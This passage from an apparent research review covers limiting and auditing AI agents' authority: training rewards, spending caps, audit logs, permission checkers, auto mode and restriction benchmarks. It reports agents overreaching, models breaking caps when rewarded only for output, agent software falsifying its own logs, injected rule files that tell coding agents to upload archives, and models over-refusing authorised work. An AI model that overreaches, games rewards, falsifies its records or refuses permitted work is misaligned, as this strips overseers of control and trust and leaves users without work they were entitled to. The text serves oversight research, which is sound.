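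4. At the end of the run, the software takes the highest rating on each dimension across all the actions and compares it with the envelope.

**excess = authority used − authority needed, or zero if that is negative**

Suppose the task is to correct the date of a concert in one file. The agent runs a command that replaces the date in every file in the folder. With invented ratings, the calculation looks like this:

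| Dimension | Rating of the proposal | Rating of the effects | Level needed | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing data | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Running code | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Reaching outside the environment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading sensitive data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Breadth of effect | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | **0.7** |
| Lasting changes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The proposal named only a folder, so the rating for breadth rises after the command runs, when the broker finds that 200 files have changed. The agent loses reward even though the date in the right file is now correct. The excess remains even if the agent's next command edits only one file, because the run keeps its highest ratings.

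The excess then enters the reward:

**reward = 0.60 × success + 0.20 × evidence + 0.10 × correct referral to a person − penalties**

"Evidence" means that the agent looked at what it needed to see before answering. The penalties are 0.20 times a weighted measure of excess, 0.75 times the severity of blocked actions, 0.12 for forbidden reads, and 0.05 each for wasteful and malformed actions. An attempt counts even if the broker stops it, so the agent loses reward if it relies on the broker to catch its mistakes.

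Under these weights, an agent that could finish only by overreaching can still score higher by doing so. A successful run scores 0.60 when the measure of excess reaches 1 and the broker blocks nothing, while a restrained run that gathers the evidence but fails scores 0.20. Tu and Tu describe their method as adding friction to overreaching runs, and they say it doesn't replace permission gates or isolated environments.

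### What the 98.48% includes

Tu and Tu tested the model on 500 new tasks, with 2,896 attempts in all. They called an attempt a safe success if the agent completed the task with enough evidence, left everything in the correct state and never exceeded the envelope seriously enough to count as an error. The safe success rate rose from 64.36% before training to 98.48% after.

About 30 of the 34 points gained came from completing more tasks. The untrained model completed about 69% of its attempts and the trained one 99%. The other 4 points came from fewer excess-authority errors, which still fell substantially, from 6.6% of completed runs to 0.8%.

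The 98.48% also comes from the best of three training runs that differed only in their random starting points, or "seeds". On a smaller set of 206 tasks, the three reached 85.98%, 97.63% and 86.29%, compared with 61.65% for the untrained model. Tu and Tu picked the second for the full test of 500 tasks. Because the 500 included those 206, they had picked a model that had already done well on many of the test questions. A developer who repeated the training might well get about 86%, which is still far above the untrained model. The two weaker models sometimes produced malformed calls to unfamiliar services, and Tu and Tu suggest starting the training with examples, as Yang and colleagues did.

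The trained model didn't need its full instructions in this environment. When the researchers cut them to one line, its safe success on the 206 tasks fell only from 97.63% to 97.39%, while the untrained model's fell from 61.65% to 57.95%. The trained model also succeeded safely in all 1,020 attempts at types of task it had not seen in training, though those tasks used the same broker and the same kinds of checks.

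On ToolPrivBench, training made almost no difference with the default instructions. The untrained model was over-privileged in 45.2% of scenarios and the trained model in 45.0%. An explicit least-privilege instruction lowered these rates to 41.2% and 37.9%, so training seems to have made the model somewhat better at following that instruction.

Tu and Tu then trained the model on 400 more tasks. Half came from the original set, so that the model wouldn't forget what it had learned. The other half were new tasks in the style of ToolPrivBench, with temporary failures and tempting shortcuts.

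| Test | After 1,500 tasks | After 400 more |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success on the original 500 tasks | 98.48% | 98.76% |
| ToolPrivBench, over-privileged, default instructions | 45.0% | **38.1%** |
| ToolPrivBench, over-privileged, least-privilege instruction | 37.9% | **26.7%** |
| FORTIS, over-privileged choice of skill | 49.5% | 48.8% |

The model improved on the test that the new tasks imitated and hardly changed on FORTIS. Tu and Tu take this as evidence that their framework generalises, and it does show that developers can reuse the method for a new type of task. But the model's learned restraint didn't transfer far beyond the kind of task it was trained on, and a developer can't write training tasks for every service an agent will use.

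### Obeying a cap and asking for a small one

An agent that chooses a weaker tool, such as the ordinary checkout instead of an administrator's override, may still have requested permission to spend up to $5,000 for a month to buy two concert tickets. The tests above don't cover how much authority an agent requests. In ToolPrivBench the agent already has permission to use all six tools, and in the training by Tu and Tu the envelope is fixed before the agent starts. The agent doesn't propose a spending cap or an expiry in either one.

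No published experiment appears to have trained agents to request smaller caps or earlier expiries. Parkinson and colleagues suggest using the price of authority as a training reward in their proposal for elastic least privilege, but they list this as a question for future research. The closest work trains agents to respect limits that others set, or trains models to estimate how much text they will need to write.

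*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) shows why agents need specific training to obey a cap. Shen gave Qwen3.5-4B computing jobs with a limit on requests to an outside service. The instructions stated the limit, but nothing prevented the agent from exceeding it. One version of the training rewarded only useful work. Another also subtracted 1 from the reward if the agent broke the rules at any point in the run.

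| | Untrained | Rewarded for work only | Also penalised for violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that broke the limit | 27.1% | **75.0%** | 8.3% |
| Useful work under a tight allowance (1 = full) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Useful work under a larger allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Rewarding only work nearly tripled the violations, because extra requests produced extra output. A developer who looked only at the output would have thought the agent had improved. These conflicts don't have to be common in training to cause violations. In another experiment, only a quarter of the tasks offered a violation that would increase the reward, yet after enough training the agent committed violations in 97.9% of restricted attempts at one type of task.

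In one pair of runs, the penalised agent made 9 outside requests under the tight allowance and 17 under the larger one, without breaking the rules in either, so it had not simply learned to avoid requests. Its compliance also carried over to new tasks in which the approval rules changed partway through. It finished these safely in 89.1% of attempts, against 53.1% for the agent rewarded only for work. Obeying a stated limit may transfer more easily than working out an unstated one, but this is only a guess because the two studies used different tasks.

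Other methods also train for obedience. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) describes training a model only on those of its own successful runs in which every call would have passed a policy check. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) includes a penalty that is zero within the budget and grows once the agent exceeds it. This penalty gives the agent no reason either to save or to use up what is left. *BudgetThinker* (2025) does give a model a reason to use up its budget of text, because its reward penalises writing less than the budget, though much less heavily than writing more. That is harmless for text, but with money it would teach an agent to spend the whole cap.

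*SelfBudgeter* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to training a model to make small requests. Before answering a mathematics problem, the model declares how many tokens, or small pieces of text, it will need. It loses reward if it declares more than it used for a correct answer before training. It gains reward for keeping its answer close to the declared length, and for correct answers near the lower end of the permitted range. A small model's answers became 61% shorter on average, with similar or better accuracy.

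The experiment had two problems that could also occur with money. When the permitted range was wide, the model began to inflate its declared budgets, because correct answers received the highest reward when they came in well under budget and the easiest way to achieve that was to ask for more. This did little damage because the declared budget was only an estimate and gave the model no authority, but an inflated spending cap would increase the most that a faulty agent could lose. When the range was narrow from the start, answers became too short for hard problems, and the model solved 10.0% of one set of competition problems, compared with 21.1% when the range narrowed gradually.

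### A reward for smaller requests

The reward below is an invented example with arbitrary weights, and nobody has trained an agent with it. Suppose the principal and the ticket seller are both simulated. The agent requests a cap and a duration, tries to buy two tickets, and can ask for more authority.

**R = S − 0.001 × unused dollars − 0.002 × unused hours − 0.05 × extra requests**

S is 1 if the purchase meets the principal's terms and 0 otherwise. Unused dollars are the sum of the caps granted for the task minus what the agent spent. Unused hours run from the purchase until the last grant expires. The cheapest acceptable pair costs $480 and takes two hours to buy.

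Measuring "unused" this way creates a bad incentive. The table compares this measure with one that subtracts what the task needed ($480 and two hours) instead of what the agent used.

| What the agent does | Score, compared with what it used | Score, compared with what the task needed |
|---|---|---|
| Requests $500 for 12 hours; pays $480 after 2 hours | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Gets the same grant; waits 12 hours and pays $500 for an equally good pair | **1.00** | 0.96 |
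| Requests $1,000 for 12 hours; pays $480 after 2 hours | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Requests $500 twice, both for the same 12 hours; pays $480 after 2 hours | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Requests $450 for 12 hours, then $30 more; pays $480 after 2 hours | 0.93 | 0.93 |

In the first version, the agent scores best by wasting $20 and ten hours, because that leaves none of its cap unused. Parkinson and colleagues report a similar worry, that employees with access budgets might spend what they had left before it expired. The second version removes the incentive, since waste no longer reduces the penalty. Adding a penalty of 0.001 for each dollar above the lowest acceptable price would make the wasteful purchase score 0.94, below the thrifty one. This added penalty works only where the designer knows that price, as in a simulation.

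Splitting a $1,000 request into two $500 requests lowers the agent's score, because the formula adds up all the caps and also penalizes the second request. If the formula ignored requests of $500 or less, the agent could collect any amount in small pieces. It also has to count money that sub-agents request for the same task. Elastic least privilege similarly bases its prices on the total authority an agent holds, so building up authority in small steps never lowers the total price. Refused requests also raise the price of later ones, which discourages an agent from asking repeatedly until somebody agrees.

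The penalty for extra requests would discourage short leases. One request counts as much as 25 unused hours, so an agent would be penalized less for holding a grant a day too long than for making a second request. The formula could instead penalize only requests that interrupt a person and exempt automatic renewals on the same terms.

**Asking for too little.** AuthBench showed that models already leave out permissions they need, and a reward for small requests could make this worse. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the seller adds $25 in booking fees. The agent can request $480 or $505. If p is the chance of needing d extra dollars, and L is the loss from not having them, the larger request is better when:

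**p × L > (1 − p) × 0.001 × d**

If the principal answers quickly, falling short costs only one extra request, so L is 0.05. The left side is then 0.01 and the right side 0.02, so the agent should request $480 and come back if the fees appear. If the principal is asleep and the tickets will sell out, falling short means failure, so L is 1. The left side is then 0.20, and the agent should request $505. If the simulated principal always replied at once, the agent would learn only to make the smaller request and would fail whenever a real principal was away. Training would therefore have to include simulated principals who answer late or not at all.

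**Expensive or uncertain tasks.** An agent that requests $2,000 for a purchase that turns out to cost $480 loses 1.52 for the unused money. That more than cancels the reward for success, so when prices are very uncertain the agent could score higher by not trying. To avoid this, a designer could limit the total penalty to 0.5. Li, Dong and colleagues similarly made every correct answer score above every wrong one. But with that limit, an agent buying the $480 tickets would lose no more for requesting $1 million than for requesting $980. The principal would still have to limit how much the agent may request, and a verifier would have to enforce that limit.

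## How can compliance be verified?

Even when an agent requests little authority and a verifier enforces every limit, an auditor or a principal who wasn't watching will want evidence of that. They could be asking about four different things, and good evidence for one may not help establish the others.

| Claim | Concert example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The action was within the grant | The agent paid $480, under the $500 cap, before Friday at 18:00 | A record of every payment, from someone other than the agent |
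| The grant was no larger than necessary | A $400 cap would have blocked the purchase | Reruns of the task with less authority |
| The agent tends to ask for little | Over many purchases, it requests about what the tickets cost | Repeated tests, including some where it ought to act |
| The action served the principal's purpose | The principal can see the stage | Judgement by someone who knows what the principal wanted |

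For example, a $480 purchase under a $5,000 grant is within the grant, but the grant was about ten times larger than necessary.

### Who writes the record

Conventional software can check a single payment against a grant by comparing the price, the payee and the time. The box office can do this at the moment it charges the card, which Santos-Grueiro calls commit-time authorisation. The check then proves that this payment met the written terms, but it proves nothing about payments that were never checked.

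*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) lists the routes that a verifier has to cover, including files, typed commands, network calls, code repositories, stored memory and other agents. It offers no guarantee for a deployment that leaves any of these routes open. According to *CONTINUITY* (2026), checking the email tool alone isn't enough, because an agent can leak the same data through a browser or with a typed command.

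An auditor therefore needs a record of everything the agent did and needs to know who wrote it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the invented example of a firm that states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Nobody can check this claim until the firm specifies the exact policy, the period, the records that would settle the question and who writes each one. Zhao narrows the claim to emails with attachments sent in March. Each email must be covered by a grant that names the recipient and the attachment, and a signed-in person must have approved the grant beforehand.

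An auditor can check the claim that every email had a matching grant against three records: the agent's log, the authorisation server's list of grants and the mail gateway's list of deliveries. For one email, the agent's log shows that the user clicked "confirm" in a chat window, and the gateway's list shows the delivery, but the server's complete list contains no matching grant, so this email alone refutes the claim. Another email also has no recorded grant, but the firm has lost the server's log for that hour, so the auditor can't tell whether the email broke the policy.

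It takes much more evidence to confirm that an agent had a grant for every email it sent than to refute it. Suppose the auditor has only the agent's log, and every email in it has a grant. The agent could have sent another email without a grant and left it out, and the log would look the same. Zhao proves that no sound rule can confirm the claim from such a log, even if the log is signed.

### Signatures and second writers

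Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, showed the limits of signed and sealed logs by making a coding agent's software falsify its own records. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The log was protected by a hash chain, in which each entry contains a short code computed from the one before. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, because it can detect later changes to an entry but not whether the entry was false when it was written.

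None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Records can also have gaps without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding tool, saved records with missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs because it discarded replies it couldn't process and didn't log that it had discarded them.

Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. When researchers altered 115 records in one place each, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised 49% of them as altered, and panels of three people recognised 37%. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 85%, but it also called 42% of the unaltered originals altered.

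The successful method used a second record. The test environment kept its own ledger of the messages between the agent's software and the model, and a program checked each record against the other. In one set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, the program caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. An outside auditor would still have to trust whoever ran the test environment.

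The value of a signed receipt also depends on who writes it. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the agent's software issues a receipt for every tool call, which exposes a model that invents calls or omits them from its report. These receipts don't protect against a dishonest operator, who controls that software. In *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), the service that receives the call signs the receipt instead, much as merchants do in AP2. The agent and its operator can't forge such a receipt, but calls to services that don't issue receipts aren't recorded, so an empty log doesn't prove that the agent did nothing. Figuera also concedes that services currently have no reason to issue receipts.

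Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, warns that an "allow" receipt shows only that a verifier permitted an action, not that the action took place. And if someone deletes the latest receipts from a chain, the rest still verify. To make such deletions detectable, the issuer has to record the number of receipts and the code of the last one somewhere it can't later change them.

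For the ticket agent, the principal's card statement is probably better evidence than any of these logs. The agent can't edit it, and it lists every payment from that card. But it doesn't cover other cards or show what the agent bought.

### Removing one permission at a time

None of these records shows whether the grant was larger than it needed to be. To find out, someone has to try the task with a smaller grant. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates this for coding agents. These agents often read a file of project rules before they start, and an attacker can add instructions to it. In the paper's main example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, and the rules tell the agent to upload an archive to an outside computer first.

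1. A language model turns the rules into a list of permissions. Here there are three: read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the outside computer.
2. The agent does the task with all the permissions, and ordinary software tests check the result.
3. Aletheia restores the project, removes one permission and runs the agent again with the same instructions. It repeats this for each permission.
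4. If the results pass the tests both with and without a permission, and removing it really did reduce the agent's access, Aletheia reports that permission as unnecessary for the task.

A file that requests n permissions needs n + 1 runs. Aletheia flagged all 314 files that contained attacks and 3 of 85 harmless ones. On the harmless files, testing took an average of 44 seconds and cost $0.22 per file.

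The perfect detection rate is partly due to the choice of task. Shi and colleagues tested every file with the same request to rename a function, which never requires stolen passwords or an upload. Attacks would be harder to distinguish from legitimate work if the task were to publish a new version of the software, since the agent would need to upload files.

Passing the tests shows that the agent can do this task without the permission, but another task may need it. The tests may leave out part of the job. If they check only the function's new name, for example, permission to update the user manual will look unnecessary. The owner also can't safely remove every flagged permission at once. If an agent has two editing tools, Aletheia flags both because the agent needs only one, but if the owner removes both, the agent can't edit anything.

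A failed run doesn't prove that the permission was necessary, because the agent may have chosen a bad plan. Aletheia also never tries narrower permissions, so a file that passes may still request too much.

Aletheia doesn't test caps or expiries, but a designer could use its method in a simulated ticket shop, repeating the same purchase with caps of $500, $490 and $480. The results would hold only for those amounts.

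### Acting when authorised, and only then

An agent's tendencies show up only over many tasks. ToolPrivBench and FORTIS measure how often agents choose too much authority, but an agent could score well by doing very little. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a test that penalises such inaction.

SudoBench has 135 pairs of scenarios set in an invented consulting firm. The two scenarios in a pair have the same request, documents and tools, and differ only in authorisation. In one pair, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a memo, which include sending a client's contact list to a colleague. In the first scenario, the agent's software labels the memo as written by a verified member of staff, so the agent should send the list. In the second, the software labels it as written by an unverified outsider, so the agent should not send the list. The agent passes a pair only if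 it gets both scenarios right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

The averages for ten models were:

| What the model had | Both halves right | Unauthorised requests refused | Authorised requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about authorisation | 5.8% | 40% | 61.0% |
| Verified author and list of permissions | 49.3% | 86% | 62.9% |
| The same, plus software that blocks every unauthorised call | 62.9% | 100% | 62.9% |

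Information about authorisation made the models much better at refusing but barely changed how many authorised requests they completed. Blocking software can't increase that number, because it can't make a call that the model never attempts.

A test that counted only unauthorised actions would badly misrank some of these models. GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6, MiMo v2.5 Pro and GLM 5.1 refused 98% to 100% of unauthorised requests when they had the full information, but completed only 33% to 61% of authorised ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorised requests but refused only 32% of unauthorised ones.

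Siu and colleagues examined 500 of the failures on authorised requests. In 22%, the model refused because the material was sensitive, such as personnel data, even though the user had permission. In 12%, it responded that some authorisation was missing when nothing in the scenario indicated this. Some of the failures occurred because the test stopped agents after five turns. Excluding those cases would raise the 62.9% to 66.7%. The researchers ran the tests in April and May 2026, so newer models may do better.

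SudoBench provides evidence of whether an agent respects the authority it has, but it doesn't measure how much authority the agent requests. A developer who wants to claim that an agent requests little authority would still have to count its requests.

### Telling the checker what is allowed

Whether an action serves the principal's purpose is harder to check with exact rules, so some coding tools have a second language model approve actions in the user's place. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* tested these checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The agents did 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and the researchers recorded each action sent to a checker.

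In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't say whose. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approves. In the original runs, the three checkers approved 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions.

The researchers then resubmitted the same actions, with and without the sentence naming the permitted environment, owner and component. Of these actions, 143 were out of scope: 24 from Claude Code, 84 from Codex and 35 from Qwen Code.

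| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | With stated scope | Authorised actions blocked: original request | With stated scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | **8%** | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | **20–26%** (two runs) | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | **20%** | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell because the checkers had been missing information. In 132 of the 143 actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything it had read. Stronger models couldn't make up for this. Codex's checker missed 77 of 84 out-of-scope actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer, which the product treats as a block.

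Some of the remaining misses happened because the checker couldn't identify the target. A command to cancel job 4172, for example, doesn't include the owner's name. The name may be in the output of an earlier command, but the Claude Code and Qwen Code checkers don't read that output. In a separate comparison across ten model settings, checkers given a stated scope approved 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations without the output and 4% with it.

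Codex made a different mistake, in effect treating a low risk of harm as a substitute for permission. In its second run, it rated 76 of the 84 actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of those, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible.

These error rates are for complete and correct scope sentences. The researchers didn't test partial or mistaken ones, or attackers who adapt to the checker. Clear scope seems to help the agent even more than it helps the checker. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the scope sentences added, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

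Many apparent failures to judge purpose were therefore failures to state scope. Once a policy states whose files the agent may delete, ordinary software can enforce the rule if it can look up each file's owner. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) also found that clearer policies help. With examples in the policy, one checker's detection rate rose from 87.8% to 98.0%, and its false alarm rate fell from 1.57% to 0.26%.

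### Leaks that no single run reveals

A checker that judges one action at a time can't detect every breach of purpose, however good its instructions. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a meeting-scheduling assistant that is allowed to reveal when its principal is free, but nothing about why the principal is busy at other times.

Suppose Monday's busy period is a team lunch, and the assistant offers Tuesday. In a second run, everything is the same except that Monday's busy period is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers Thursday. The principal is free on both days, so neither offer breaks a rule. But the choice of day depends on the reason for Monday's appointment, and someone who noticed the pattern could learn from it. The policy that the assistant breaks is:

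**same request and same free times → same offer**

A single run always satisfies this policy, because there is no other run to compare it with. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never flags a compliant run will therefore never flag anything. Pandey and colleagues found that nine language models approved nearly all the individual actions in a pair of runs that together violated the policy, but recognised the problem when they saw both runs together.

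An auditor can look for these leaks by replaying a task with only the private detail changed. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so the auditor has to repeat each version many times to tell a leak from random variation.

### Harm within the limits

An agent can pass all these checks and still defeat the purpose of the intent, for example by spending the full $500 on seats with a blocked view. Haryanto's *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI* discusses a similar case, in which an agent may recommend spending only if the company keeps at least six months of cash. An agent could meet that condition by choosing an optimistic forecast.

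Haryanto proposes checking each action in stages. Conventional software first applies the hard limits, then a second model compares the action with written guidance, such as an instruction not to rely on optimistic forecasts when cash is tight. If the action is outside the mandate or raises a concern under the guidance, a person named in the mandate decides. The model can change an approval to a refusal or a referral, but it can't overturn a refusal by the software. This order would prevent a checker from excusing a breach of a hard limit because the risk is low, provided the limit is already encoded in the software.

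Haryanto accepts that no set of rules captures everything a person intends, and that people are a weak last line of defence. An attacker could send someone 200 harmless referrals a day for two weeks, then add a harmful one on day 15, when they have stopped reading carefully. The proposal is a position paper without experiments, so how well the stages work together is untested.

The division of work is effective for spending, which a cap limits, but less effective for private information, where preventing harm depends on the guidance and the person alone.

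### An audit design

Nobody has tested the following design as a whole. It combines the methods above for a company whose agents buy tickets for customers.

The company would need five records, most of them from someone other than the agent:

| What to log | Who writes it | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| The mandate, the grant and any revocation | The customer's wallet or an authorisation server | What the agent had permission to do |
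| Every request for authority, including refused ones | The server that issues grants | How much the agent asks for |
| Every decision, with the exact order and the rule applied | The verifier | Why an action went ahead or failed |
| Every completed purchase | The ticket seller and the bank | What actually happened |
| Every task that ended without a purchase | The agent's software, checked against customers' reports | Whether the agent refused legitimate work |

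The grant should be on record before the agent starts. A draft on the IETF's site, the Delegation Receipt Protocol, has the user sign the scope and time window and publish them to a log that nobody can rewrite. Refused requests should be logged too, because an agent that asks for $5,000 every day and gets $500 looks restrained in a log of approvals. Tu and Tu's broker counted the attempts it blocked. The verifier also has to record its reasons because, as *Faramesh* (2026) argues, a log of actions can't show why the system allowed them. Surapani and colleagues would also record the purpose, what each tool returned and the chain of delegation at the time of the call, with sensitive details removed.

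Software can compare every payment from the bank with every approval from the verifier, so sampling is unnecessary. A payment without an approval suggests that the agent bypassed the verifier, but an approval without a payment may only mean that the sale fell through.

Purpose needs human reviewers, who can read only a sample. They should take random cases from the approved purchases, the refusals and the tasks that ended without a purchase, and add any unusual ones separately. If they find no violations in n random purchases, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below:

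**3 ÷ n**

Finding no bad purchases in a sample of 300 suggests that the rate of bad purchases is below about 1%, which could still mean 100 in 10,000. The company could also rerun its most common tasks in a simulated shop, removing permissions one at a time and changing the authorisation in pairs.

Four measures would summarise the results:

- **Excess requests:** requests for more than the task needed ÷ all requests
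- **Missed violations:** out-of-scope actions approved ÷ all out-of-scope actions
- **False denials:** authorised actions refused ÷ all authorised actions
- **Unused authority:** what the grant allowed − what the agent used, with separate figures for dollars, hours and operations

False denials should include refusals by the agent as well as by the verifier. They deserve as much attention as missed violations, because most actions are legitimate. If 50 of 1,000 proposed actions were out of scope, Qwen Code's checker, at its error rates with the original requests, would block about 286 actions, only 10 of them correctly. With the scope stated, it would block 59 actions, 40 of them correctly. Haryanto suggests also counting how many cases go to a person and how many of those referrals were unnecessary.

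Unused authority is the easiest of the four to calculate and to misuse. As with the training reward for smaller requests, an agent could make the figure look better by overpaying and waiting. Some of the margin may also have sensibly allowed for booking fees. The figure is more useful for setting future grants than for scoring agents. If customers approve $1,000 caps for a hundred similar purchases and none costs more than $520, the company should suggest a lower cap.

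## What do tight limits cost the user and the task?

A lower cap or an earlier expiry limits what a faulty agent can do, but it can also stop an agent that is working properly. The agent then has to ask for more authority, and the work pauses until somebody answers.

### The case for broader authority

A person can hand a long job to an agent with broad authority and leave. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that under the coding agent's default prompts "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". The self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has finished code to review by morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If those agents' authority expired at midnight, they would do no more work that night.

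Broad authority also helps an agent recover from surprises. A coding agent may discover at 02:00 that it needs a package from a server nobody listed as allowed. If it has open network access, it can download the package and carry on. Such surprises will happen regularly, since models often fail to predict which permissions a task needs.

Answering routine permission prompts also takes time. In Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people approved or refused 18 actions one at a time. They took an average of 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action. At that pace, 200 prompts would take 26 minutes.

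Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode, which replaces most prompts with an automated check, produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Auto mode may not be the cause, because the busiest developers may also be the most likely to turn it on.

The strongest argument against tight limits is that frequent prompts can drive users to remove them. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can do almost anything its user can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that automatic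 approval contributed to 80 of them.

This argument counts against frequent prompts more than against limits themselves. A $500 cap doesn't require the user's attention until the agent reaches it.

### Approval fatigue

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

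The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have cared less than they would at work. People who click quickly may also be the ones who reach 50 prompts, which would exaggerate the decline. But auto mode's lead is so large that neither problem is likely to account for all of it.

Developers report similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. About a third of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved requests by default. Most (81%) were more willing to grant access when its scope was clearly bounded. People may therefore resist bounded grants less than broad ones, although they could also approve bounded grants too easily.

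Setting rules in advance to reduce prompts worked poorly in Yan's study. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated assistant for a day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action, another only those that a model passed on to them, and a third began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

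| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | **39.6%** |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. A limit set in advance saves attention only if the user is willing to have it applied without a prompt. When the prompts came, the group approved two-thirds of the excess actions they saw. Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead, only 15 were approved automatically under an "allow" rule. The study doesn't establish why people who had written rules then approved more, and nobody's real money was at stake.

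### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, starts from an earlier finding that users accepted about 93% of permission prompts. Auto mode sorts actions by risk. Reading files and editing files inside the project go ahead without review, because reading changes nothing and version control can undo the edits. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow them. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for approval.

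The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter errs towards blocking, and a slower check reconsiders whatever the filter blocks.

| | Ordinary actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | **17%** |

The second stage removes nearly all the unnecessary blocks but also lets through more of the actions the check is meant to stop. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Tu and Tu note that outside testing has found a higher miss rate.

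In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. The checkers given an explicit statement of scope made fewer such mistakes, which suggests a written mandate would help here too.

A blocked agent gets the reason for the refusal and an instruction to find a safer way, so it can keep working without waiting for the user. The user hears about it only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A mistaken block therefore usually means one retry. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

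### Boundary-Bench

A restriction that never prompts the user can still make the agent's work harder. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured this with Boundary-Bench, which runs coding agents under three levels of restriction. The first gives the agent administrator rights, open network access and free use of the file system. The second removes only the administrator rights. The third also limits the agent to a fixed list of about 200 internet domains, makes most of the file system read-only and blocks every way to regain administrator rights. Twelve agents attempted 89 tasks three times at each level.

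At the strictest level, every agent's success rate fell, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and its running costs rose by between 16% and 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but by far the largest rise in cost. Excluding seven tasks that the rules made impossible, the drop in success ranged from 2.4 to 13.5 points.

The tasks differed widely, which the average does not show. Each task comes with a reference solution, and Davidovich and colleagues checked which of these still worked at the strictest level.

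| Tasks that were still possible | Success with no restrictions | Success at the strictest level | Cost compared with no restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 whose reference solution still worked | 73.8% | 71.8% | 1.14 times |
| 32 that needed a different solution | 70.3% | **54.5%** | **2.59 times** |

Tight limits do little harm when they fit the usual way of doing the task. When they didn't fit, agents seldom gave up and instead built workarounds, such as compiling a blocked tool from its source code. Many ran out of time or produced a wrong answer. A company can anticipate some of these problems by running a known solution under its proposed rules before it gives the task to an agent.

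The agents in Boundary-Bench learned of each restriction only when something failed, and they had no way to request an exception. A bounded intent could state the limits at the start and let the agent ask for wider ones, so it might hinder the user and the task less than these figures suggest. Boundary-Bench also doesn't test spending caps or expiries.

### Temporary permissions on phones and in browsers

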